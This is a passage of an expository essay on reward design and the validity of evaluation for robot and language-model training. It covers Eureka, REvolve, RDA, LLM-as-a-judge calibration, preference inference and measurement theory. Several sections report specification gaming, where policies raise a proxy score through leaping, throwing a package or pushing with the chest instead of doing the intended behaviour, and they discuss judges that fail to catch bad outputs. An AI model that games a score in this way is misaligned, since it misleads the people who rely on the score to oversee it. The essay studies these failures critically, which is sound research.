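Stipulating F also decides far more than stipulating a unit does. Converting inches to centimetres multiplies every length by 2.54, so the longest table is still the longest, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that such a change loses no information about the objects. But changing F from speed to speed minus a penalty for violence can put a different robot first, much as measuring tables by weight instead of length can put a different table first.

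### What validity would require

If F doesn't define success, it may still measure it. Psychologists have thought about this problem longer than engineers have, because few of the attributes they test for, such as anxiety, have an agreed standard of measurement. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the classic account in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is meant to measure. On their account, researchers establish it by predicting a network of relations between the attribute and other things, then checking whether the scores fit. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, scores should rise before an exam, fall after effective treatment, and depend little on vocabulary size. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the theory of anxiety rather than the questionnaire.

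For the humanoid's F, the network might include the following predictions:

- A policy with a high F keeps most of its speed on slightly rougher ground, or after a shove to the torso.
- It keeps its speed when the simulator works in smaller time steps. (A gait that relied on errors in the simulated contact between foot and floor probably would not.)
- People who watch it without knowing its score call what they see running.

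None of these checks is exotic, but they all need information that F does not contain.

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected the network in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They thought psychology had too few established laws to build one, and that correlations were the wrong kind of evidence for defining validity. On their account, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

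The two accounts can disagree about the kettle task. Suppose every policy trained so far that brings the spout to the bucket also pours. F would then correlate perfectly with pouring, and a modest network of predictions might well hold up. However, whether water flows has no effect on the score, so on the causal account F is an excellent measure of how close the spout is to the bucket but does not measure pouring. This conclusion is more useful to anyone about to run a search, because nothing in the scoring enforces the correlation and a later policy can break it.

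Even so, the causal condition is too weak for a fitness score. Running better makes the humanoid faster, so good running is one cause of a high F, but leaping is another. A few lucky guessers make the results of a school test only a little noisier, but a search keeps whatever scores highest, so one easy alternative route can determine the result. A fitness score therefore needs the intended behaviour to be the only practical way of getting a high value, which is a stricter condition than a test has to meet under either account.

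Both accounts also assume that there is an attribute to measure, and "intended behaviour" is an awkward candidate because, unlike a person's height, it depends on somebody's wishes as well as on the robot's movements. A film crew might want exactly the leap that the engineers reject. The policy and its F would be the same for both groups, but the policy would match only the film crew's intention. Since nobody's wishes have any effect inside the simulator, differences in the match can't by themselves cause differences in F.

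The designers can get round this by naming properties they want in the movement, such as an upright torso, alternating feet and light impacts. Those are attributes of the right kind, and a formula can measure them. Whether the list is complete still depends on what the designers want. Cronbach and Meehl's account fits this case better, since the network can include the designers' reactions to clips.

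The designer's preferences may also be less complete than F implies. *Measurement in Science* points out that relations among numbers do not always correspond to relations among the things measured. F ranks all policies in a single order, from worst to best, but a designer may prefer the jog to the leap and have no settled preference between a quick run with flailing arms and a slower one with quiet arms. If she has no preference between those two runs, the difference in their F scores does not estimate anything she intends.

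### Agreement on ordinary behaviour

In practice, people trust a score mostly because it agrees with their own judgement on the cases they have looked at. A robot that lies on the floor scores near zero on F, one that staggers scores a little higher, and one that runs scores much higher. This agreement is Bridgman's overlap condition, and his caution about it applies here.

One of his own examples shows why. A driver can work out the car's speed from the milestones on the road and the clock on the dashboard. Someone at the roadside can use the same milestones with clocks fixed to the road. At 100 kilometres an hour, relativity makes the two answers differ by about four parts in a quadrillion, which no instrument in the car would reveal. At 99% of the speed of light by the roadside clocks, the driver's method gives about seven times the speed of light, and its result grows without limit as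 the roadside speed approaches that of light. Both procedures are coherent, but measurements at ordinary speeds could never have shown how much their results differ at high speeds.

Bridgman encountered a similar problem in his laboratory work, with larger consequences. He detected the pressure at which a metal changes its crystal structure in two ways, by a jump in its volume and by a jump in its electrical resistance. Jeffery, Barnett and colleagues (1966), in *Pressure Calibration to 100 kbar Based on the Compression of NaCl*, recount that he made the two scales agree below 30 kilobars (a kilobar is about a thousand atmospheres), but that for barium they then gave 59 and 78 kilobars. Some researchers wondered whether these were two different changes, until an experiment measured volume and resistance in one sample at the same time and found a single change. Researchers later attributed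 the error to uneven pressure in the device Bridgman had used to measure resistance.

Physicists adopted the volume scale, with small corrections. Jeffery and colleagues tested it by embedding metals in ordinary salt and using X-rays to see how closely the salt's atoms had been squeezed together:

| Transition | Accepted pressure (kbar) | Pressure from salt (kbar) | Accepted value too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
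| Bismuth, first | 25.4 | 24.8 | 2% |
| Thallium | 36.7 | 34.6 | 6% |
| Barium | 58.8 | 53.3 | 10% |
| Bismuth, upper | 88 | 73.8 | 19% |
| Tin | 114 | 92 | 24% |

The first two gaps are no larger than the experimental error, so someone who had compared the scales only up to 37 kilobars would have had no good reason to doubt either. The last column is based on the salt values being correct, and they depend on a partly theoretical curve for how salt compresses. But whichever scale was wrong, their agreement at low pressures did not extend to high pressures.

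Jalloh explains why such cases are hard. Spring gauges, for example, read differently when pressure is rising than when it is falling, and Bridgman found that this error could be negligible at low pressures and grow at high ones. Physicists can check a new instrument against an old one only in the range that both cover. Beyond that range, they have to assume that an error too small to notice has stayed small. The philosopher Eran Tal argues that they must also assume from the start that both instruments measure the same quantity, because otherwise a difference between their readings would not count as an error.

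Jalloh thinks physicists can do somewhat better than assume. Any formula for pressure must have the dimensions of force divided by area, which are mass/(length × time²). The formula for pressure in a mercury column, height × density × gravitational acceleration, has these dimensions. A formula that failed this check could not be measuring pressure, however well its numbers agreed. Passing doesn't prove that a formula measures pressure, but the check doesn't depend on how any particular gauge works. Jalloh adds that sciences without a system of dimensions will have to look for support elsewhere. Reward design is in that position. A reward equal to speed minus a penalty for violence passes the check whatever the size of the penalty, provided the penalty's weight has suitable units, and "as intended" has no dimensions to compare the reward with.

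A search makes the problem worse than it was for Bridgman. The gauges misread his barium, but that wasn't why it was in the press. A search selects policies for their high F, and F can be high because the score is wrong in the policy's favour. Suppose, generously, that the designers could give each policy a true value V, so that F = V + E, where E is the error. For nearly all policies, E is close to zero and V is at most 5, but one policy in 10,000 has a V of 1 and an E of 6, for an F of 7. Designers who check 200 policies at random have a 98% chance of seeing none of these, in which case they will find that F closely matches their judgement. A search through 50,000 has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one, and will rank it above every policy the designers would have wanted. Training can find such a policy much sooner than random sampling would if small changes towards the odd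 behaviour each raise the reward a little.

More checks on ordinary policies would do little to show whether a score can define success. The barium question was settled by taking both measurements on one sample at the pressure where the scales disagreed. The equivalent for a robot is to have a person watch the policy that scored highest.

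## People as the evaluator

A person watching a robot can apply standards that nobody has written as a formula. Ma and colleagues tried this with the humanoid by removing F from the search. GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round instead of 16. After a policy had trained on it, a person watched the robot and wrote a comment in everyday language, and this comment replaced the automatic feedback.

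The first reward function mostly rewarded forward speed, and the robot moved in what the person called a forward squat jump. The person asked for running instead, so GPT-4 added a reward for alternating legs, a penalty for having both feet off the ground and a reward for an upright torso. The robot then alternated its legs, but its torso was so low that the gait looked like a duck walk. GPT-4 penalized a low torso, and the robot started hopping on one foot. In the fourth reward function, GPT-4 tried to stop the hopping but dropped the penalty for a low torso, so the person asked GPT-4 to restore it.

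Some of this code did not match GPT-4's description of it. The term for alternating legs measures the difference between two joint positions at a single moment, so a robot could keep it large by holding an uneven pose. The penalty for leaving the ground is also odd, because a runner has both feet off the ground at once during every stride. Nobody had to find these flaws in the code, because the person was commenting on what the robot did.

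### What the viewers gave up

Ma and colleagues then showed two videos, in random order, to 20 students who had no part in the research. One showed the gait shaped by the comments, and the other showed the gait from the best reward *Eureka* had found when selecting for speed. A large majority preferred the gait shaped by the comments, which was a bit slower but which Ma and colleagues describe as safer and more stable.

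Most viewers preferred a policy that gave up some speed for stability, although the task was described as making the humanoid run as fast as possible. That policy was worse by F and by the literal wording of the task.

This is good evidence that F left out something people cared about, but weak evidence for the method. All 20 people judged the same two videos, and comments from someone else might have led to a gait they liked less. One comparison also can't show how much speed people would give up. In the invented example, if someone prefers the sprint to the leap, we learn only that she would give up more than a sixth of a unit of speed to avoid a unit of violence. We don't learn whether she would also prefer the jog to the sprint.

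### Turning comparisons into fitness

People used comments to tell GPT-4 what to change, but each round produced only one candidate, so they had nothing to choose between. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) had people select among candidates as well. They argue that *Eureka* faces a chicken-and-egg problem, because anyone who could write a good fitness function for driving could probably write a good reward function too. People can still recognise good driving, so *REvolve* uses their choices in place of the fitness function F.

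For a simulated car, the search works like this:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and a policy trains on each.
2. Evaluators watch pairs of clips from different policies, each 30 to 40 seconds long. They pick the better clip or call a tie, and tick boxes for what was satisfactory and what needs improvement.
3. A program turns the choices into ratings with the Elo system, which chess players use for rankings.
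4. The program picks parents from the stored reward functions, favouring high ratings. GPT-4 either changes one component of a parent or combines components from two parents. Its prompt includes the ticked comments.
5. New policies train on the new reward functions, and people compare them with one another and with older policies. The program keeps a reward function if its rating is at least the average for its group.

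The search evolves 13 groups separately, with occasional exchanges of members, so that one early favourite does not take over. It runs for seven generations, and in each, 10 evaluators judge 20 pairs apiece, for a total of 200 comparisons per generation. Training required more resources than the judging. One generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 high-end GPUs, so Hazra and colleagues could run each search only twice.

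Every policy starts with an Elo rating of 1500. Before policies A and B are compared, their ratings σ give an expected result for A:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400))

The actual result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A's rating then changes by 32 × (result − E). If two policies at 1500 meet, the winner rises to 1516 and the loser falls to 1484. An upset changes the ratings more, so a policy at 1400 that beats one at 1600 gains about 24 points.

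Hazra and colleagues also applied the method to a humanoid and to a robot hand that opens a door. At the end, new evaluators compared the best policies from each method. The versions marked "score" used a hand-written fitness score and automatic feedback instead of people.

| Source of the policy | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| *REvolve*, people | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
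| *REvolve*, score | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| *Eureka*, people | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| *Eureka*, score | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert's reward function | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

The gap of 11 points between the human driver and the best car means little, because a single comparison between two equally rated policies opens a gap of 32. The advantage of using people is more consistent. With the same search method, it comes to 46, 72 and 70 points on the three tasks, so by the Elo formula the new evaluators should favour the policy from the people-guided search about 57% to 60% of the time. (The true preference could be stronger, since ratings stay close to 1500 until a policy has had many comparisons.)

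It isn't clear, though, that the people's choices produced this advantage, because the evaluators also supplied the ticked comments. The automatic feedback for driving was dense and covered collisions, speed and distance, but Hazra and colleagues call it sparse for the humanoid (its velocity) and the robot hand (the steps it took to succeed). On those two tasks especially, GPT-4 may have written better reward functions because the comments contained more information about what was wrong. This would also explain why the people-guided search did better on the hand-written fitness scores than the search that used those scores for selection.

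Hazra and colleagues needed those scores for part of their comparison because an Elo rating only measures how a policy fared against the others it met, so the best of a bad group can have a high one. But one of their own tests shows how misleading a hand-written score can be. They used the best reward functions to train new policies in a new simulated scene with heavier traffic, where a run ends early if the car hits something or breaks the speed limit. A human driver completed all 1,000 steps and scored 0.75. The car trained on *REvolve*'s reward function scored 0.68 but lasted only 135 steps on average, a difference anyone watching would have noticed.

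### The same choices from opposite wishes

Using people's choices as the fitness score assumes that those choices reveal what people want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that an observer can't infer what a person wants from choices alone, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

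They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any R, some planner would produce that behaviour, because a planner can be defined to produce it regardless of the reward.

Suppose a rater always picks the jog over the sprint and the leap, and the sprint over the leap. Here are three accounts of her:

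| Account | Jog | Sprint | Leap | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants R | 3 | 2 | 1 | Picks the higher value |
| Perverse, wants −R | −3 | −2 | −1 | Picks the lower value |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | Picks the gentler clip out of habit |

All three accounts predict the same choice for every pair. But a designer who wants to give her the robot she wants should build the jogger if the rational account is right, the leaper if the perverse one is right, and any robot if she is indifferent.

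Showing her more clips would not help. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, points out that two theories that always make the same predictions keep the same relative probability whatever the data. Which theory is right matters a great deal if the aim is to satisfy her, but not if the aim is only to predict her choices.

Preferring the simpler theory, as scientists often do in such cases, gives little reason to favour the rational account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account. The perverse rater sounds contrived, but a program can turn the rational account into the perverse one by flipping two signs, one in the wishes and one in the planner, so the two lengths are almost equal. The indifferent account needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Every account that fits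 must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the indifferent one.

A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to specify where the person goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account is longer, but they don't prove it. The sign-flipping result is firmer, although it assumes a programming language in which simple operations have short programs.

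People infer each other's wishes every day, and their conclusions often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that people can't have learned them from observing behaviour alone.

This reply is convincing about the perverse rater, since nobody who runs *REvolve* needs to worry that the evaluators secretly want the car to crash. Shared assumptions help less when both accounts of a choice are sensible, as in a poker example from the same paper. Alice has a very strong hand, Bob is playing confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and judge from the odds that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She is acting rationally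 in both cases, but what she wants in one is the opposite of what she wants in the other.

A rater comparing driving clips may pick the smoother car because she likes smoothness itself, or because she takes it as a sign of safety. The difference doesn't matter while smooth cars are also safe. But a search that keeps whichever car looks smoothest in a 40-second clip may eventually find one that is smooth and unsafe, and raters will rate it highly.

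### A written reward as evidence

Inferring what people want requires assumptions, and it helps to state those assumptions openly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) explicitly assumes that a written reward function is evidence of what its designer wants, but is reliable evidence only for the environment she designed it for.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects only dirt and grass, so she rewards fast progress and discourages crossing grass. Then the robot encounters lava, which she never considered. The reward function doesn't discourage crossing lava, so a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight through.

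Their method starts from an assumption about how designers work:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V measures how good the resulting behaviour is in the training environment, judged by the true reward. Designers tend to write reward functions that produce the behaviour they want there, and β measures how reliably they do so. Applying Bayes' rule to the written reward function then gives a probability for each possible true one. The training environment contained no lava, so a true reward that heavily penalizes lava explains the engineer's choice exactly as well as one that ignores it. The robot can therefore learn about grass from her reward function, but not about lava.

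To see what the robot should do about this, suppose the short route is worth 10 before counting lava and crosses two lava cells, while the detour is worth 7. The robot considers three values for a lava cell equally likely.

| Value of a lava cell | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 7 |
| 0 | 10 | 7 |
| 5 | 20 | 7 |
| Average | 10 | 7 |
| Worst case | 0 | 7 |

A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava still drives into it if it maximises average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. They acknowledge that this caution has a drawback. The robot would avoid the unfamiliar cells even if they contained gold.

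The researchers tested the method on simulated maps in which 5% of the test terrain was lava. The robot avoided lava well when it had a separate input for each type of terrain, and the method also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no input for lava. The method did worse when a classifier trained on the familiar terrains labelled the ground first, because it then had to reason from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are not a simple weighted sum of the sensor readings. No engineer took part in these tests. The researchers drew the written reward functions at random in the simpler tests and set the values themselves in the harder ones.

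The method depends on several assumptions that the robot can't check:

- The designer has a true reward in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the method, states that the designer knows it implicitly. Someone who has no opinion about a robot's arms until she sees them flail doesn't fit this description well.
- The true reward, or something close to it, is among the possibilities the robot considers. If the robot's only information about terrain is colour values, perhaps no weighting of them amounts to "avoid lava".
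- The robot knows which environment the designer had in mind.
- The designer does nearly as well as possible in that environment, and her errors are not systematic.

The Hungry Thirsty experiment casts doubt on the last assumption. One participant chose sensible-looking values that rewarded endless drinking, and this error was not random. A smaller β would make the robot rely less on the reward function, but β does not capture which way the designer tends to err. Taking β to be positive is also a normative assumption. With a negative β, the same formula describes a perverse designer, and the robot would infer the opposite wishes.

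*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea by having the designer write a separate reward function for each of several environments. The robot combines them as independent pieces of evidence about one true reward. Writing for one environment at a time is presumably easier, but the reward functions may not be independent. A designer who mistakenly uses rewards to mark good moments will probably do so in every environment, and the robot would treat ten reward functions with the same mistake as strong evidence for it.

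### When raters want different things

*Inverse Reward Design* assumes one designer with one true reward, whereas *REvolve* combines the choices of ten evaluators into one rating. Combining their choices works well if the evaluators want the same thing and differ only through lapses of attention, because such errors tend to average out, but other kinds of disagreement don't.

Suppose six evaluators firmly want a cautious car and four firmly want a brisk one. The cautious car wins 60% of the comparisons, and after enough of them its rating settles about 70 points higher. The gap would be the same if all ten evaluators slightly preferred the cautious car and each chose it six times out of ten. Similarly, the two cars get equal ratings whether the evaluators are evenly split between firm preferences or see no difference. Recruiting more evaluators of the same kinds makes the rating more precise,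 but no one can tell from the rating which situation produced it.

Cartwright and Runhardt (2014), in *Measurement*, explain why such disagreement need not involve a mistake. One of their examples is civil war, for which researchers commonly require fighting inside a country, active participation by its government, effective resistance from both sides and a minimum number of deaths. Two scholars who set different minimums may agree on every death but disagree about whether Somalia was in civil war in a given year. Cartwright and Runhardt argue that these scholars are often measuring different concepts under one name.

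They call civil war a Ballung concept, a term the philosopher Otto Neurath took from the German word for a dense cluster. The conflicts we call civil wars resemble each other like members of a family, with no single feature that they all share. The best definition depends on its purpose, so a definition that helps prevent armed conflict may be of little use for limiting the spread of HIV during a conflict. Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) make the same point about disability, which can mean different things in describing an individual and in setting a policy goal.

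"Good driving" seems to be a concept of this kind. A passenger with a bad back, a passenger who is late, and a cyclist in the next lane would look for different things in the same clip. Even if each judged attentively and consistently, they would still disagree.

Cartwright and Runhardt recommend a table of indicators for concepts with several important aspects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of their view, a single number would lose part of the meaning. For the car, the table might have columns for comfort, caution and pace. *REvolve* already collects something like this in its ticked boxes, but it passes them only to GPT-4 and selects by the single rating. Selecting from a table is harder because a program could discard any car that another beats in every column, but several would usually remain, and somebody would have to decide how much pace to give up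 for more comfort.

That decision can favour some people over others. Cartwright and Runhardt describe a change to the US Consumer Price Index, which helps determine social security and veterans' benefits. Experts adjusted the index because more people were shopping at discount stores. But many elderly people and poor veterans could not easily get to those stores, so the new index reflected their costs less accurately and put them at a disadvantage. A panel of ten volunteers could favour passengers over cyclists in the same way without intending to.

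A single evaluator may not be consistent either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's statements about their own values changed with the order of the questions. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. People can also change their criteria while grading. An evaluator whose answers change may have been careless, or she may have learned something about what she wants.

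*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) stresses that how researchers ask for ratings matters when more than one rating can be correct, either because the item or the criteria are ambiguous or because raters disagree on principle. Researchers often use human ratings to decide which AI model can stand in for human evaluators. The study finds that the possibility of several correct ratings affects which model they select and what they then conclude about the systems it rates. For example, an evaluator who has to choose between two careful drivers will name one, but if asked whether each drives acceptably, she may say yes to both. A model that prefers the other driver would be wrong according to her choice but right according to her separate ratings.

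## AI models as the evaluator

Each generation of *REvolve*'s search needed 200 human comparisons, and watching the two clips in each comparison took about a minute. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can compare clips at any hour for very little money, so several groups have used one as the evaluator. Their loops need no formula for F, and people have much less to watch, but anyone running such a loop needs a reason to trust the model's judgments.

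### Frames of a robot pushing a box

RDA, short for Reward Design Agent, uses GPT-5 both to write rewards and to judge the results. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a search in which a humanoid should walk to a package, stand behind it, keep in contact with it and push it to a target:

1. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks (seven for the package) and writes eight candidate reward functions, with components for the subtasks.
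2. A policy trains on each candidate, and the simulator records three runs of each policy.
3. For each run, GPT-5 receives a set of frames together with the values of the reward components at those moments. It describes what the robot did in each subtask and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
4. A program averages the scores over subtasks and runs, and keeps the candidate with the highest average. This average takes the place of F.
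5. GPT-5 may reword one subtask, and then revises the reward code to fix the failures it described.

In one round the robot moved the box by leaning its upper body on it. A score based on the box's position would have been as high as for a proper push. GPT-5 gave half marks for placing both hands on the box and reworded that subtask to require continuous contact with both palms. The revised code multiplies the reward for forward motion by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so a robot that pushes with its chest or with one hand gets almost no reward for moving the box.

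On four whole-body tasks of this kind, RDA's policies succeeded slightly less often than *Eureka*'s but had an average alignment of 0.70, compared with 0.47 for *Eureka*'s. *Eureka*'s humanoid often threw the package to the target. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the alignment scores were closer, at 0.95 for RDA and 0.87 for *Eureka*.

The "alignment" scores come from another model's judgment. GPT-4.1 received five videos of each policy, four times each, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the behaviour matched the instruction. (Lee and colleagues say they then divided the ratings by 5. That can't produce a value below 0.2, but one reported score is 0.08, so the conversion must have been different.) They chose GPT-4.1 over GPT-5 to reduce bias between the model that designs and the model that grades. That is a sensible precaution, but OpenAI trained both, and the paper reports no human ratings to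 compare with GPT-4.1's.

RDA's judge also depends on the candidate reward function it evaluates. It is prompted to describe the behaviour from the images, then classify success using the reward values, which that function produces. *Eureka* once wrote a spin penalty that hardly applied to fast spinning, and a judge that read this component would find little sign of a problem. The frames might still show the spinning, but video has limits for human judges too. In *A Bird's-Eye View*, human ratings of task completion correlated at only 0.26 with the benchmark score on the suite that contains the package task.

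### Comparing drivers in Gran Turismo

RDA scores each policy separately, whereas *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used models to compare policies in pairs. (This is Michel Ma, not the Ma of *Eureka*.) The task was to win races while obeying standard racing rules and showing good sportsmanship, and the search had no fitness score.

In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions, a filter kept five, and a car trained on each. For each pair of cars, GPT-4.1 received up to three minutes of driving from both, split into 15-second segments, as images and game data. It wrote a comparison for each segment, and a language model read all the comparisons and named the better driver. A Bradley–Terry model, which turns wins into ratings much as Elo does, then used the results from all ten pairs to pick the best car. One researcher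 watched only that car and wrote a comment for the next round.

To test the judge, ten people who knew the game labelled pairs of cars from video:

| Compared with a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Another person | 78.5% |
| Model with video and game data | 74.1% |
| Model with game data only | 71.5% |
| Model with video only | 63.0% |

Most of the judge's skill evidently came from the game data. With only the video, which is what the people had, it scored much closer to the 50% expected from chance.

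A model could agree with people more often than the 78.5% of the time that they agree with each other, though Michel Ma and colleagues treat that figure as an upper bound. Suppose each pair has a right answer and people make independent mistakes. People would then agree with each other 78.5% of the time if each was right about 88% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with them about 88% of the time, and the model, which agrees with them 74.1% of the time, would be right about 82% of the time. On these assumptions, the model makes about 1.5 times as many mistakes as a person.

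The search still depended on a person's comments. With them, all ten runs ended with a car that met the limits on collisions and time off the course. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of the ten runs did, although the same kind of judge picked the cars. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because it was prompted to describe the driving without calling anything good or bad, while the person was free to criticise. The prompt for revising the reward labels the comment "ground truth" feedback, and the model's comments presumably appeared under the same label.

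### Grading language models

Developers of language models have made the same substitution on a larger scale. In a standard training method, people choose the better of two answers, and a separate reward model learns to give each answer y a number r(y) such that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(y₁) / (exp r(y₁) + exp r(y₂))

The language model is then trained to produce answers with a high r. In training on AI feedback, a model chooses between answers in place of people. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model picked the less harmful answer according to written principles, while people still chose the more helpful one. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers began using judge models' verdicts for reward modelling, to compare models and to filter training data once those verdicts matched people's well enough on many open-ended tasks.

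*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) helped establish the use of AI models as evaluators. MT-Bench is a set of open-ended questions with follow-ups, and GPT-4 grades the answers. The paper warns that these absolute grades may shift if the judge model changes.

*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses these grades to choose how models should learn from preferences. It starts from DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For each pair, ρ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more the model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than it did before this training. DPO minimises log(1 + exp(−βρ)), where β is a constant, so the penalty shrinks as the model shifts towards the chosen answer.

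GPT-4 proposed other formulas as code. A program trained a language model with each formula, GPT-4 graded the resulting model on MT-Bench, and the grade went back to GPT-4 for the next proposal. This is the loop from *Eureka* with a training objective in place of a robot's reward and a judge's grade in place of F. After about 100 formulas, the researchers tried the best ones on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives two of these formulas, with DPO twice because the researchers also tested an official release of a model trained with it:

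| Objective | MT-Bench grade (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 12.8% |
| DPO, official release | 7.810 | 14.7% |
| DBAQL | **7.978** | 11.4% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | **14.8%** |

The formula with the highest grade, DBAQL, did worse than DPO on the second benchmark. A program that returned the top scorer would have returned DBAQL. Lu and colleagues instead highlighted DiscoPOP, which did consistently well on further tests:

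(1 − σ) × log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + σ × exp(−βρ)

Here σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as ρ increases, so the formula gradually shifts from DPO's penalty to an exponential one. The improvement is hard to judge. Two models trained with the same DPO formula differ by 0.078 on MT-Bench, nearly as much as DBAQL's lead of 0.090, and on AlpacaEval the official DPO model scores about the same as DiscoPOP.

A GPT-4 model also graded AlpacaEval and wrote the answers that the new models had to beat. So GPT-4 proposed the formulas, graded them in the search, and graded the test of whether the search had worked. AlpacaEval's makers had checked its grades against 20,000 human annotations, and trust in the result depends heavily on that check.

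### The experimenter's regress

Physicists once had to decide whether to trust a new kind of detector without knowing what it ought to detect. In the late 1960s Joseph Weber, at the University of Maryland, hung aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne in vacuum chambers and fitted them with crystals that turned tiny vibrations into electrical signals. A passing gravitational wave should make a cylinder ring. Because a passing lorry should too, Weber looked for moments when two cylinders about a thousand kilometres apart rang together, and in 1969 he announced that he had found them.

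The waves Weber reported were far stronger than astronomers thought possible. Other groups built detectors and found nothing, and by 1975 most physicists had rejected his claim. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed many of those involved and argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that the experiments alone could not have settled the dispute. A good detector is one that gives the right result, so physicists had to know whether strong waves reach the Earth to tell whether Weber or the other groups had poor detectors. But they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

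Collins contrasted detecting gravitational waves with building a type of laser, where anyone could tell whether the machine worked because a working one vaporised concrete. Gravitational-wave researchers had no agreed sign of success. He thought scientists broke the circle by other means, including their opinion of a colleague's skill and the influence of a forceful critic.

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied in 1994 that physicists had good reasons for their choice. One was calibration, which means testing an instrument on a known signal. Before measuring an unknown spectrum, a physicist can check that a spectrometer gives the familiar lines of hydrogen. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their cylinders and recovered them. Their method of analysis found these pulses better than the one Weber preferred. He answered that real waves might have a different shape,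 so they also ran his analysis on their own data and still found nothing.

Franklin also pointed to plain mistakes. Weber had reported that his detector and one at Rochester picked up signals at the same time, but the two sets of records turned out to be four hours apart.

Collins answered that a calibration pulse is only a substitute for a gravitational wave. The test is informative only if the cylinder responds to an electrical push on its end in much the same way as it would to a wave, so anyone who accepts the test has already assumed something about what the waves are like. Franklin granted that calibration wasn't decisive in this case, though he thought it usually is, and he based his conclusion on the critics' evidence as a whole.

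Franklin seems right that the physicists had good grounds, and Collins seems right that calibration can't supply all of them. Weber's critics could answer his objection about shape only by trying his analysis too, and even then a defender could have imagined some other kind of wave.

The regress can also count against a good instrument. In the early 1900s the botanist Mikhail Tswett separated leaf pigments into coloured bands by pouring a leaf extract through a column of powdered chalk, a method he named chromatography. A chemist could have checked whether the powder had changed the pigments by comparing the bands with pure samples, but the method was supposed to provide those samples. Richard Willstätter, the leading chemist of plant pigments, and Arthur Stoll tried the method with a harsher powder, which destroyed the chlorophyll. Most chemists neglected chromatography until a group in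 Heidelberg revived it in 1931.

A failed repetition was poor evidence against the method because the powder mattered so much. Better evidence came from techniques that used no powder, since an error in the powder could not have produced their results. In 1864 George Stokes had shaken leaf extracts with different solvents and concluded that they contained two green and two yellow substances, and Willstätter himself later separated two forms of chlorophyll with solvents.

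### Human labels as the known signal

Judge models risk the same circularity. A good judge rates the better robot higher, but if no formula determines which robot is better, someone has to judge the robots to find out. In practice, researchers calibrate a judge on examples that people have already labelled.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested 14 language models as judges of advice that language models had written about 366 faulty Python programs by students. Human experts labelled the advice from six of the models as valid or invalid. Labelling the advice from five of those models took an estimated 200 hours. Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid advice but rejected less than 25% of the invalid advice. Overall accuracy hid this failure to reject invalid advice because only about 7.5% of the advice was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would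 have been right more than 92% of the time.

The consequences follow from a short formula. If a fraction g of the advice is valid, the judge approves a fraction

P = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − b)

where a is the share of valid advice it approves and b is the share of invalid advice it rejects. Take a = 0.96 and b = 0.25. When 92.5% of the advice is valid, the judge approves 94.4%. If the share of valid advice falls to 50%, it still approves 85.5%. Someone who saw only the judge's figures would notice a modest decline in a system that had become useless.

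With human labels to estimate a and b, one can solve for g:

g = (P + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

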